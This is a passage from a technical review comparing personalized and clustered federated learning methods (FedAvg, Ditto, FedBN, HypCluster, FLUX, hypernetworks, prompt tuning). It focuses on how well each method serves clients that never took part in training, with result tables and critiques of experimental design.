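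FedBN and Ditto were better than plain FedAvg for participating writers but useless for new ones. Neither method specifies which model a new writer should get. Ditto and two combinations built on it all scored exactly 2.20% on new writers, although their scores on participating writers differed, which suggests that new writers under Ditto were given untrained starting weights. The three also tied on each of the other two datasets. Ditto trains its global model just as FedAvg does, so a new writer using that model instead should reach about 82%.

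FedBN instead fails because the normalisation values in the server's copy of the model don't match the new client's data or the well-trained shared layers it receives. A little fine-tuning mostly fixes this. Even so, fine-tuned FedBN scored 2.07 points higher than fine-tuned FedAvg on participating writers and 2.07 points lower on unseen ones.

A penalty like Ditto's doesn't always make accuracy collapse. pFedMe, which uses one, reached 87.50% on participating writers and 82.76% on unseen ones. The highest score on unseen writers among all 24 entries was 85.76%, from a combination of four techniques that included fine-tuning. That is 0.8 points above FedAvg with fine-tuning alone, and a gap this small may be due to chance when the higher score is the best of 24. Chen and colleagues also found that client-model methods usually need much more computation and communication than ordinary federated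 training.

Client models can also help the clients that a shared model serves worst. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy at the low end of the range on FEMNIST rose from 69% with FedAvg to 72% with fine-tuning and 78% with Ditto. Their baseline for training on pooled FEMNIST data looks unreliable, though. It scored only 74.51%, over nine points below FedAvg, whereas Yuan and colleagues found pooled training slightly better than FedAvg on similar handwriting data.

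### Two datasets that say little about newcomers

The other two datasets in the same comparison provide much weaker evidence. For SST-2, the earlier task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, Chen and colleagues split the data by label among 50 clients. FedAvg scored 74.88% on participating clients and 80.24% on unseen ones before fine-tuning, and 74.14% and 83.28% after it. Scores were higher on unseen clients than on participating ones in 16 of the 24 entries.

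Being left out of training can hardly help a client, so the ten held-out clients were probably easier. Client sizes vary widely (mean 1,364 examples, standard deviation 1,291) and the scores are weighted by size, so one or two large clients can dominate the average for ten. It is also easy to score well on a client whose texts nearly all have the same label, particularly after fine-tuning. In any case, a label split like this hides the participation gap.

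PubMed is a network of scientific articles linked by citations, and the model classifies the articles by topic. It is one of the datasets with only five clients, so the test uses a single new client.

| Method | Four participating clients | One unseen client |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 85.56 | – |
| FedAvg | 87.27 | 72.63 |
| FedAvg, then fine-tuning | 87.21 | 79.78 |
| FedBN | 88.49 | 52.53 |
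| Ditto | 87.27 | 2.84 |

Fine-tuning improved the new client's score by seven points but did not help the participating clients. This would be expected if the new client's data were unusual, but one client is too few to establish that. Even for participating clients, federated training scored less than two points higher than local training.

### Adapting on clients that never trained

In Motley, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, every client in the phone-like tests is new. These tests use EMNIST handwriting, Stack Overflow posts, Landmarks (photos of famous places, grouped into 1,262 clients) and TedMulti (next-word prediction on English and Spanish text, with 4,184 clients). Each test client adapted the model on half of its examples, and local training started from scratch on the same half. Scores are average accuracy per client, in percent.

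| Dataset | Local training | Global model | Fine-tuning | Clients worse off | Nearest-neighbour mixing | Clients worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 59.4 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 5.2% | 87.6 | 19.8% |
| Stack Overflow | 6.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 14% | 27.5 | 23.6% |
| Landmarks | 17.3 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 5.6% | 73.5 | 5.6% |
| TedMulti | 5.6 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 40% | 16.2 | 34.4% |

Local training performed worst on every dataset by a wide margin. These clients have only about 55 to 200 examples each, and their models gain most of their ability from the federation. On Landmarks, however, fine-tuning scored 21 points higher than the global model alone. One likely reason is that a client's photos show only a few of the collection's many places, so a little training teaches the model which answers are likely. The random division into halves may add to the effect, because near-identical photos from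 one visit can end up in both halves.

Fine-tuning also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, from 10 to 6 points on EMNIST and from 16 to 11 on Landmarks. Fine-tuning all layers worked better than fine-tuning only the last one. Nearest-neighbour mixing beat the global model on all four datasets but never beat fine-tuning, and it made more clients worse off on EMNIST and Stack Overflow.

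The gains on the two text tasks were small. On TedMulti, fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy for 40% of clients. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to three causes. Some clients have too few training examples. Others have so few test examples that an apparent loss may be noise, and when the team shrank the test halves on Stack Overflow, the measured gains and losses varied more widely. Finally, all clients used the same learning rate and number of passes, which suited most of them but not all.

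Letting each client choose its own settings did worse on Stack Overflow than using shared settings, apparently because a client with little data can't distinguish good settings from those that score well by chance. The learning rate with the best average accuracy was not the one that harmed the fewest clients, so the best choice also depends on the aim.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a client should fine-tune only if it has enough data, or accept the new model only if it beats the global one by some margin on held-out examples. Clients have little data, and holding out examples leaves less for adaptation. When the team cut the adaptation halves to 50% and then 25% of their size, the accuracy of both fine-tuning and nearest-neighbour mixing fell quickly. With 50 held-out examples, each one changes the measured accuracy by two points, so the check would often miss a true gain of one or two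 points.

Adapting a model to one client also makes it worse on other clients' data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 passes and tested each model on the client's own held-out data and on a random sample of data from all test clients. More passes improved the score on the client's own data and lowered the score on the random sample. Nearest-neighbour mixing gave a similar or slightly better trade-off. For a phone, the random sample represents a change in the owner's habits after the model has been fitted to the old data.

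### Organisations that all take part

Motley's three tests for organisations show whether a client model gains anything from the federation, though they have no unseen clients. One test uses vehicle data from 23 sensors and is scored by accuracy. In the other two, the model predicts a number, so a lower error is better. One of these uses records from 139 London schools, and the other uses brain images from an Alzheimer's disease study, divided among nine clients.

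| Method | Vehicle (accuracy, %) | School (squared error) | Brain images (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 93.7 | 0.0121 | 0.0177 |
| Global model | 88.6 | 0.0130 | 0.0141 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.9 | 0.0116 | 0.0124 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | 92.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0126 |
| Ditto | 93.8 | 0.0114 | 0.0134 |

On the vehicle data, the client models perform much better than the global model, but a sensor that never joined the federation would do almost as well as the best client model.

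The brain images gave the opposite result. Local training did worst, although these clients hold about 5,400 examples each, more than in either of the other tasks. How much data a client needs to train a good model alone depends on the task, and a neural network for images needs far more than the linear models in the vehicle and school tests. With so much data per client, separate fine-tuning settings for each client also worked better than common ones. Fine-tuning made the model worse for none of the nine clients, compared with 33% of clients in the school data.

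### What local training costs on pooled data

Hussaini and colleagues measured the same trade-off using only participating clients. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ran FedAvg for 100 rounds with all clients taking part, and tested the model before and after each client trained it for five passes over its own data. In the table, "own" is the score on a client's own data and "pooled" is the score on all clients' test data, both in percent.

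| Clients' data | Own, before | Own, after | Pooled, before | Pooled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of classes for all | 64.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 59.1 |
| Milder label split | 62.3 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 49.6 |
| Two classes per client | 31.1 | 88.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |

With two classes per client, the clients' pooled score is nearly the lowest that a good client model could get. A model that can only predict its own two classes scores a fifth as much on the pooled data as on its own, so at most 20%. A fifth of the clients' own-data score of 88.0% is 17.6%, almost exactly their pooled score. Five passes over the data therefore erased nearly everything the global model had learned about the other eight classes. On MNIST, the easier set of handwritten digits, the same training raised the own-data score from 85.7% to 99.4% and lowered the pooled score from 85.8% to 30.0%. A client's own two digits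 can account for only about 20 of those 30 points, so the models still recognised about 13% of the images of the other eight, though the pooled score varied by about seven points between runs.

The size of the gain on a client's own data also depends on the split. Most of the jump from 31% to 88% comes from having to choose between two classes instead of ten, and local training alone reached 85.7%. Under the milder split, in which clients held uneven mixes of more classes, the same five passes raised accuracy by 2.6 points on a client's own data and lowered it by 12.7 on the pooled data. When all clients had the same mix, local training lost about six points on both, since the clients had nothing to specialise in and overfitted to their few examples. The clients differed only in label mix, so the results are weak evidence about clients whose inputs look different or for whom the same input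 has a different right answer.

Hussaini and colleagues' own method starts each client's next round from a blend of its previous model and the new global model. New clients receive the global model first, so its performance matters for them. With two classes per client, an even blend produced a global model that scored 44.9% on the pooled data, against 31.1% for FedAvg. Under the milder split, the blend scored 55.6% and FedAvg 62.3%. Keeping some of each client's own model between rounds seems to help the global model only when clients have very little in common.

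They also ran APFL, in which each client trains a mixture of a local and a global model. With ten clients and the milder split, it beat fine-tuned FedAvg on clients' own data (72.8% against 71.9%) and on pooled data (64.6% against 61.4%). With 100 clients, it scored 13.5% on own data, barely above guessing. The team used the settings from APFL's original paper without tuning them, so the low score may be due more to those settings than to the method.

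### A withheld activity

*FedAvg for HAR*, from July 2026, uses natural clients. Fifteen people wore accelerometers during eight activities, including walking, running, sitting and jumping, and each person's recordings formed one client. The networks trained for 200 rounds, and the scores are averages over five runs.

The researchers conclude that federation makes clients better at handling unfamiliar data, because the federated client models were more accurate (above 0.8) than locally trained models (0.3 to 0.6). But the client models were tested on their own data and the locally trained models on the pooled data of all clients. When both were tested on the pooled data, the client models reached 0.55 to 0.7 against 0.3 to 0.6 for local training, which supports the same conclusion with a smaller margin.

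In a second experiment, the researchers removed one activity from each person's data before training, in rotation, so that each activity was missing for one or two people. They then tested every model on the removed recordings. Local models scored zero because they had no examples of the activity. The global model did better than the client model for all 15 people, and for many of them it did better on the missing activity than on the ordinary test.

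A client could therefore keep both models and use the global one to detect activities missing from its own training data. The test favours the global model, because at least 13 other people supplied examples of each missing activity. Surprisingly, a model trained on pooled data had the same examples but did much worse than the global one. The pooled model may have learned to recognise each person's movements and to rule out the activity that person never performed.

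### Weights made to order for a newcomer

A hypernetwork gives new clients an option between using the global model unchanged and fully fine-tuning it. *Hypernetworks for Model-Heterogeneous Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one that can serve clients whose networks have different sizes and designs. A client sends the server only the number of weights in its network. The hypernetwork turns each vector of 64 numbers into a block of 3,072 weights, and the server joins the blocks and cuts off the excess. A network with 100,000 weights needs 33 vectors, or 2,112 numbers.

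When a new client joins, the server freezes the hypernetwork and fits only the client's vectors. In this example, that means adjusting 2,112 numbers instead of the 100,000 that fine-tuning would adjust. This reduces the risk of overfitting, but the client can only get weights that the hypernetwork can produce. Fitting the vectors still requires labelled examples.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 80 clients with photos from CIFAR-100 and held out 20. The held-out clients quickly reached about the same accuracy as the participating ones, up to 20% higher than with competing methods. When clients used five different network designs, the lead was up to 50%. In a harder test, new clients used network designs that had not appeared in training, so the server also had to train a new output part of the hypernetwork. The method still beat local training and the other available baselines.

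In a second version, the hypernetwork also generates a small global model. Clients train this model too and use its predictions to guide the training of their own models. This version did better for new clients with familiar model designs, but made no clear difference for those with unfamiliar ones.

It is hard to tell how much better this is than ordinary fine-tuning, because the baselines do not include fine-tuned FedAvg, a strong competitor in both benchmarks above. With 100 participating clients and ten classes per client, the first version scored 63.3% on clients' own data, against 40.4% for local training and 24.8% for FedAvg. The FedAvg figure is for a global model that must choose among 100 classes.

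FRAMP, the method in *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning*, requires less of a new client, which needs no labels and does no training. The client passes its examples through a fixed feature extractor with random weights and sends the server the average output, a descriptor of about half a kilobyte. The hypernetwork turns the descriptor into a full model, and the client keeps only as many of the largest weights as its device can handle. In the tests, devices could hold 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 or all of the model. The clients that take part in training also keep their internal representation of each class close to an average across clients.

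The experiments divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 clients by label and excluded 20% of the clients in each size group. FRAMP's accuracy for the excluded clients stayed close to its level when they took part. When every client of the smallest size was excluded, accuracy for that group fell, but less sharply than with FIARSE, the strongest competitor.

A separate test on participating clients measured how much the descriptor contributes. On CIFAR-10, FRAMP scored 79.1% on clients' own data. It scored 76.5% when an arbitrary identity code for each client replaced the descriptor, and 75.2% when one shared model replaced the hypernetwork. Generating separate models therefore added about four points, more than half of which came from information about the client's data. An identity code also wouldn't work for a new client, because the hypernetwork would never have trained on it.

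Both teams made their newcomers from label splits, so a newcomer differs from the participating clients only in its mix of classes, and the vector or descriptor can convey little else. FRAMP's descriptor is also limited because it contains no information about labels. If two people type the same words but want different continuations, their descriptors are identical and the server sends them the same model. Vectors fitted to each person's labelled examples could differ.

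## Experiments on models shared among similar clients

A client with little data may do better by sharing a model with similar clients than by fine-tuning alone or using a model made for all clients. Training such cluster models requires a way to judge which clients are similar without seeing their data. New clients also need a way to identify which model suits them.

### Splitting clients by the direction of their updates

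Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, start from the point where FedAvg's global model stops changing because the clients' updates average to about zero. Either each update is itself close to zero, which means that one model suits all clients, or the updates are still large but point in different directions.

Suppose there are two groups of clients with losses $F_1$ and $F_2$, holding shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the data. Where training stops, the weights $w$ satisfy

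$$a_1 \nabla F_1(w) + a_2 \nabla F_2(w) = 0 .$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients are not zero, they must point in exactly opposite directions. The server can detect this from the cosine similarity of two clients' updates $u_i$ and $u_j$,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert},$$

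which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. With enough data per client, it is close to 1 within a group and close to −1 between the two groups. The algorithm works as follows.

1. All clients train a global model with FedAvg until the average update is close to zero.
2. The server looks at the largest update from any single client. If that is small too, the algorithm stops and everyone keeps the global model.
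3. Otherwise the server computes the similarity of every pair of clients. It divides the clients into two groups so that the highest similarity between clients on opposite sides is as low as possible.
4. It accepts the division only if that similarity is low enough, given an assumed level of noise in the updates.
5. Each group carries on with FedAvg from the current weights, and the server repeats the procedure within each group.

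Each time the server divides a group of clients, it keeps the group's model and the updates that the clients sent just before the division, so that it can place new clients later. A new client, which must have labelled examples, trains the first global model on them and joins the side containing the update most similar to its own. It repeats this at each division it reaches until it joins a group that the server never divided. Sattler and colleagues describe this procedure, but their experiments include no new clients.

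In one experiment, 20 clients in four groups shared the CIFAR-10 photos, and each group scrambled the ten labels differently. The global model stalled at about 20% accuracy. After clustering divided the clients three times, at rounds 50, 100 and 150, accuracy was close to 60% for all of them. This setup strongly favoured clustering, because when four groups label the same photo differently, a global model can match only one of them.

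Another test trained a model to predict the next word on 20 clients, each with news articles on one of four topics. The algorithm found the four topics. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell from about 43 to below 36, while a global model trained for as long stayed at 42.

The algorithm can divide clients cleanly even if they did not form groups beforehand. In the earlier example of hospitals estimating an average blood pressure, a hospital's update at the global average points up if its own average is higher and down if it is lower. The similarity between two hospitals' updates is therefore 1 if they are on the same side of the global average and −1 if they are on opposite sides, even if the hospitals' averages are spread evenly. The algorithm would divide such hospitals at the global average, then divide each half again, and stop only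 when the remaining updates fell below its threshold.

### Letting clients pick the model with the lowest loss

HypCluster, the cluster method that Mansour and colleagues analysed, and the nearly identical IFCA rely on the clients to sort themselves. The number of clusters $k$ is fixed in advance. In each round:

1. The server sends all $k$ cluster models to the participating clients.
2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and picks the lowest.
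3. It trains that model and returns the update, along with the model's number.
4. The server averages the updates for each model separately, as in FedAvg.

A new client carries out only the second step and keeps the model it picks. It needs only a few labelled examples because it compares finished models instead of training one. When Wu and colleagues cut new clients' adaptation data to a quarter, HypCluster held up well while fine-tuning quickly lost accuracy.

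Sending $k$ models increases the communication in each round, and training is unstable. When the models started from random weights on the EMNIST handwriting data, every client chose the same one after a few rounds. This is probably because more clients choose a model with a small early lead, so it gets more training and becomes better for everybody. The same thing happened on the other three phone-like datasets. Starting from separately trained FedAvg models helped, but with more than two clusters the clients often still ended up in one.

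The table shows accuracy, in percent, on clients that took no part in training, with two clusters per dataset. For the "best of two" row, Wu and colleagues trained FedAvg twice and let each new client pick the model with the lower loss. Those two models were trained without clustering, so any gain comes only from choosing between them.

| | EMNIST | Stack Overflow | Landmarks | TedMulti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
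| One global model | 84.4 | 26.9 | 56.4 | 16.0 |
| Best of two global models | 86.0 | 27.1 | 56.4 | 16.3 |
| Cluster models | 89.7 | 27.3 | 57.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned global model | 90.3 | 28.2 | 77.3 | 16.2 |
| Clients in the larger cluster | 52.6 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 54.7 |

On EMNIST, the cluster models beat the better of two global models by 3.7 points, and the writers divided almost evenly between the two clusters. The cluster models evidently specialised in different kinds of writer, although the experiment doesn't show what distinguished the two kinds. On Stack Overflow and Landmarks, most clients ended up in one cluster, and the gain over choosing between two global models was less than a point. Fine-tuning did 20 points better than the cluster models on Landmarks, probably because a model shared by hundreds of photographers can't reflect the few places each one visited.

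HypCluster correctly separated TedMulti's English and Spanish speakers, but the cluster models were no more accurate than the best of two global models, each trained on both languages. This is probably because the input already reveals the language, so a global model that has just read three Spanish words can predict a Spanish one. Clustering can help more when two groups need different predictions for the same input, which never happens here.

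Specialising also made HypCluster less accurate than the other methods on the random sample of data from all test clients, when the methods were compared at the same accuracy on clients' own data.

The results for organisations were more favourable to clustering. On the vehicle data, four cluster models reached 92.5%, against 88.5% for the best of four global models, but local training reached 93.7%. On the data from London schools, three cluster models had the lowest squared error of any method, 0.0112, compared with 0.0116 for fine-tuning and 0.0129 for the best of three global models. Each school has only about 111 records, too few to train a good model alone, and in theory sharing with similar clients should help in such cases. On the brain images, two cluster models did slightly worse than the best of two global models (0.0137 against 0.0133), and about seven of the nine clients shared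 one cluster.

### Comparing clients' data

Other methods compare the data more directly. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for its inputs before the final layer. Two clients whose embeddings form similar clouds of points probably have similar inputs. The earth mover's distance measures the difference between two clouds as the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

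1. Each pair of clients exchange the embedding parts of their locally trained networks.
2. Each client runs its data through both networks, scrambles the results with a random projection unknown to the server, and uploads them.
3. The server measures the distance between the two clients' data once for each network. From each result it subtracts the distance between one client's own training and validation data, which shows how far apart two samples from the same source tend to be.
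4. If both remaining distances are below a tolerance, 0.025 in most experiments, the server links the two clients. Clients with identical sets of links form a cluster.

The method determines the number of clusters automatically and takes about 9% longer than training without clusters. But every pair of clients must exchange networks, which suits tens of organisations better than millions of phones. The method does not use labels, and its proof assumes that a given input has the same correct label everywhere. If two clients hold the same kinds of photo but label them differently, the distance between them is close to zero and they end up in the same cluster, whereas clustering by update direction would separate them.

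*FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reduces each client's data to a short list of statistics. A shared network and a compression step turn each example into ten numbers. The client reports the mean and variance of each number, both over all its examples and for each label. With ten labels, that makes 220 values. The server groups the clients with a density-based algorithm, which finds crowded regions and so doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance.

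A new client without labels can still compute the first 20 values, which are computed from all its examples together. The server assigns it to the cluster whose average is closest. These values describe only the inputs, and Fenoglio and colleagues note that the server can't use them to place a client when the clusters differ only in how they label the same inputs. FRAMP's descriptor has the same limitation.

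| Method | Evidence of similarity | What a newcomer needs | Can it separate clients that label the same input differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered federated learning | Direction of updates | Labelled examples to train on | Yes |
| HypCluster and IFCA | Loss of each cluster model | Labelled examples to compare models | Yes |
| Embedding distance | Embeddings of the inputs | A locally trained network | No |
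| FLUX | Statistics of the inputs, overall and per label | Unlabelled examples | During training, but not for newcomers |

### How well the methods recover known clusters

Zhang and colleagues made four copies of CIFAR-10, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and gave each copy to ten clients. All models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers gave the competing clustering methods the true number of clusters or tuned them to find it. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true ones, and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters or a single cluster of all clients.

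| Method | Average accuracy, % | Worst client, % | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| True clusters, given in advance | 94.8 | 93.0 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance | 94.8 | 93.0 | 1.00 |
| IFCA | 92.1 | 89.3 | 0.44 |
| Clustered federated learning | 90.1 | 87.6 | 0.00 |
| FedAvg | 90.1 | 87.8 | – |
| FedClust | 75.0 | 65.6 | −0.01 |

Clustered federated learning matched FedAvg almost exactly, so it probably never divided the clients. FedClust, which compares the clients' weights, had about the same Rand index but was 15 points less accurate, which suggests that it divided them wrongly. In this test, the right clusters raised accuracy by nearly five points over a global model, but wrong ones could lower it by three times as much.

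*One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* also uses update directions but doesn't wait for training to finish. The server tracks the typical distance between clients' updates, called the temperature, and divides the clients in the first round that the temperature rises. The experiments covered 40 scenarios, combining five image datasets, four ways of dividing the labels and 15 or 30 clients in three groups. The best version, which uses the density-based algorithm HDBSCAN, had a Rand index of about 0.95 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the first 50 rounds. Even a perfect division after two rounds would score 0.96 on this measure.

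The unclustered global model had an F1 score of 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on MNIST, while the cluster models reached 0.65 and 0.96 on clients' own data. On the server's label-balanced test set, the clustering methods all scored about the same and the unclustered model did best. The clusters differ only in their labels, so part of the gain on clients' own data comes from having fewer labels to choose from, as with client models on label splits.

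In the same experiments, clustered federated learning did not divide the clients on CIFAR-10 or the two medical datasets. Its thresholds depend on the size of the clients' updates, which varies greatly between tasks. A threshold of 0.35 worked on MNIST, but a search up to 185 found none that worked on CIFAR-10. Sattler and colleagues had separated their CIFAR-10 clients easily, but they used a small network and scrambled labels.

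### Placing newcomers without labels

Fenoglio and colleagues tested ten competing methods in two ways. In one test, every client used the model of its true cluster. In the other, the method had to assign each client to a cluster without being told the true one. The table gives results for the second test, in percent. For the first four datasets, they created differences in appearance, label mix or labelling rules, at eight levels of severity.

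| Dataset | FedAvg | IFCA | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.6 | 78.2 | 94.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 68.8 | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Office-Home | 37.1 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, AUC) | 56.1 | 58.5 | 78.6 |

Accuracy depends heavily on which model each client gets. FedDrift, another clustering method, scored 91.1% on MNIST when each client got the right model but only 65.1%, far below FedAvg, when the right model had to be found. The drop occurs because FedDrift, like Ditto, has no rule for new clients.

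FedAvg uses the same global model in both tests, yet it scored 80.9% on MNIST in the first and 85.6% in the second. The two tests must cover different data, probably because the second leaves out clients with conflicting labels, which FLUX can't assign to a cluster. FLUX's rise from 92.5% to 94.0% therefore doesn't mean that guessing a client's cluster works better than knowing it.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Training lasted only ten rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is very low. On the X-rays, FedAvg did barely better than guessing, so much of FLUX's 22-point lead may reflect an undertrained global model. On Office-Home, where the clusters were art, clip art, product pictures and photos, the gain was two points.

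### Does similarity predict who gains from whom?

Most of these experiments test whether a measure can recover groups that the researchers already know. A high Rand index shows that the measure distinguishes the groups, but not whether a client will get better results by sharing a model with a particular partner.

On larger networks, update directions are a poor guide even to the known groups. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* reports how often two clients from different groups were further apart than two from the same group. This held in every comparison on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, with a much deeper network, it held in 69% of comparisons on average and in only 40% in one scenario (chance would give 50%). HDBSCAN still found the groups in that scenario, probably because it clusters by local density and some groups were much more spread out than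 others. A client that chose its nearest neighbours by distance could easily have picked partners from the wrong group.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that distances between vectors of millions of weights or updates carry little information, and prefer embeddings because these are much shorter. The distance between two clients' embeddings depends on the direction in which it is measured. On PACS, a dataset of photos and drawings in four styles, a network trained on art paintings placed the other styles relatively close, perhaps because the paintings are varied. The method links two clients only if the distances in both directions are small, so it ignores any difference between the two. The gains from sharing a model can also be one-sided, as they were in the three-client experiment by Sun and colleagues.

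Testing on clients' own data can also miss clustering errors. Zhang and colleagues gave one group of clients photos from five CIFAR-10 classes, and a second group photos from the same classes with a small coloured patch that revealed the label. IFCA apparently merged the two groups. Its model scored 97.6% on the first group's ordinary photos, practically the same as a model trained with the true clusters. When the researchers added misleading patches to those photos, the IFCA model's accuracy fell to 77.7%, while the other model's stayed at 97.6%.

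### Planted clusters and natural ones

Nearly all the large gains come from clusters that the researchers built into the data. Wu and colleagues object that many studies assume a particular structure and then modify the data to fit it. They accept this as a sanity check, but it can't show how much the methods would help in a real federation. Rotating photos by 90 degrees or scrambling their labels creates sharply separated groups. Real clients may differ gradually, in which case the number of clusters and the borders between them are partly arbitrary.

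Results on the natural datasets are mixed. In the seven tests by Wu and colleagues, cluster models clearly beat a choice among ordinary global models on three (handwriting, vehicle sensors and schools). They made little or no difference on the other four, including the one where the clusters matched a real division between languages.

The four styles in PACS are real, but Zhang and colleagues created the 18 clients, giving each one only photos, art, cartoons or sketches. Their method recovered the four styles and reached 92.5% accuracy on clients' own test data, the same as training with the true clusters, while IFCA reached 90.4%. They did not compare against FedAvg, but clustered federated learning scored 86.0% with a Rand index of 0. If it again kept all clients in one cluster, their method's gain over a global model is about six points.

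Real organisations seldom hold only one kind of data. Fenoglio and colleagues divided the chest X-rays into two groups by whether they were taken from the front or the side, then into four by adding the patient's age, and into eight by adding sex. These differences occur in real data, but a real hospital X-rays men and women of all ages, from both angles. Its scans would belong to several clusters, and any one cluster's model would suit only some of them. The hospital would do better to choose a model for each scan.

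Soft clustering is designed for such cases. Each client gets a weight for every cluster and helps to train several models. In tests so far, it has done worse than assigning each client to one cluster. On the rotated CIFAR-10 photos, the best soft method reached 93.6%, against 94.8% for embedding distance, but every client there belonged wholly to one cluster, so soft methods had nothing to gain. On Fenoglio and colleagues' MNIST data, a soft method called FedEM scored 50.0%, far below FedAvg. Soft methods are also harder to extend to new clients, which generally need labelled data to work out their weights.

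### Testing cluster models on new clients from each cluster

A direct test of specialisation to similar clients would hold out some clients from every cluster before training. Each held-out client would use half its data to find its cluster, and the researchers would score every cluster model on the other half. If the models have specialised, a held-out client should get the best results from its own cluster's model, followed by the global model and then the other clusters' models. The hospital calculation gave this order, with the wrong cluster's model by far the worst. A control would train models for randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, since choosing among several models brings some gain by itself.

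None of these studies reports the whole test in its main results. Wu and colleagues come closest. In their phone-like tests, they evaluate cluster models on new clients and compare the results with one global model and with the best of several. They don't report how well each cluster's model performs on clients from the other cluster. That would be easy to check on TedMulti, where the clusters are known to be English and Spanish.

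Fenoglio and colleagues test how new clients are placed in clusters, but they report averages over all clusters, with no separate score for clients given another cluster's model. Sattler and colleagues score cluster models only on the clusters that trained them, as do Zhang and colleagues. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* compares data from inside and outside each cluster, but only to judge how well highlighted pixels explain a model's predictions. Its accuracy scores come from participating clients' own data and the server's balanced test set.

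## Experiments with pre-trained models fine-tuned across clients

In most of the experiments so far, clients trained a fairly small network, often from random weights, so nearly everything it learned came from their data. Many newer studies start from a large model already trained on public data and let the clients change only a small part of it. In these studies, a test on unseen clients partly measures what the model had learned before federated training began.

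### Training a small part of a large model

The original weights stay frozen, meaning that training doesn't change them. Clients train a small addition, usually a prompt or an adapter.

A prompt here is a short list of trainable vectors that the model receives along with its input. A vision transformer, for example, cuts a photo into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Clients might add ten more vectors and adjust them until the frozen network classifies their photos well. The vectors don't have to correspond to words.

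An adapter is a small set of extra weights inside the network. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, so clients train and send only 16,000 numbers.

Clients can share an adapter, keep it private, or do both. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *HiLoRA*, give client $i$ the sum of a global adapter, an adapter for its cluster $j$ and one of its own:

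$$W_i = W_0 + B_{\text{global}}A_{\text{global}} + B_{j}A_{j} + B_{i}A_{i} .$$

Starting from a strong pre-trained model could shrink the participation gap. If the unseen clients are a random sample, any gap before clients train the model is due to chance. Training only a small set of added parameters then changes the model only a little and leaves little room to store the peculiarities of particular clients.

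Specialising a pre-trained model to each client may also help less, because a model that already recognises dogs in photos, cartoons and sketches leaves less for a client model to add. But pre-training doesn't provide information about which classes a client has, or which answer is right when two clients label the same input differently. It also improves local training, so federated training has to beat a stronger baseline.

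### Newcomers on DomainNet and CIFAR-100

pFedBayesPT, the method in *Towards Instance-wise Personalized Federated Learning via Semi-Implicit Bayesian Prompt Tuning*, makes a prompt for each image.

1. The frozen transformer processes the image, and the method hides about a tenth of the resulting features at random.
2. A small trained network turns the remaining features into the mean and spread of a prompt for each layer.
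3. During training, the method draws a prompt at random from that distribution. At test time it repeats the process with five random maskings and averages the five predictions.

Clients share the small network and an ordinary prompt used for all images. A newcomer can therefore get suitable prompts without having taken part.

The first test used ten classes from DomainNet, which has six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos and sketches. Six clients held one or two domains each. In a second test, 100 clients held five or ten classes each from CIFAR-100. Half the clients took part in training, and the rest were unseen. Each unseen client then trained its own classification head, the network's last layer, for five passes over its data. The table gives accuracy on the unseen clients, in percent.

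| Method | DomainNet, 1 domain each | DomainNet, 2 domains each | CIFAR-100, 5 classes each | CIFAR-100, 10 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared head only, no prompts | 81.0 | 84.3 | 94.5 | 89.1 |
| Shared prompts at the input (FedVPT) | 84.8 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 90.3 |
| Prompts generated per client (pFedPG) | 88.7 | 89.1 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Prompts selected per image (SGPT) | 89.2 | 90.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
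| pFedBayesPT | 90.3 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 96.1 |

The methods that fit prompts to each image did best, and pFedBayesPT led SGPT by about one point throughout. pFedPG had failed on held-out clients in an earlier test, but it did well here because new clients could adapt both their head and the descriptor that the method uses to generate their prompts.

Much of the accuracy comes from the frozen network and the newcomers' own labels. With five classes per client, the method without prompts was within four points of the best. It scored 94.5% on newcomers, whose heads could specialise in five classes, but only 74.9% on participating clients in the main experiment, where all clients shared one head for 100 classes.

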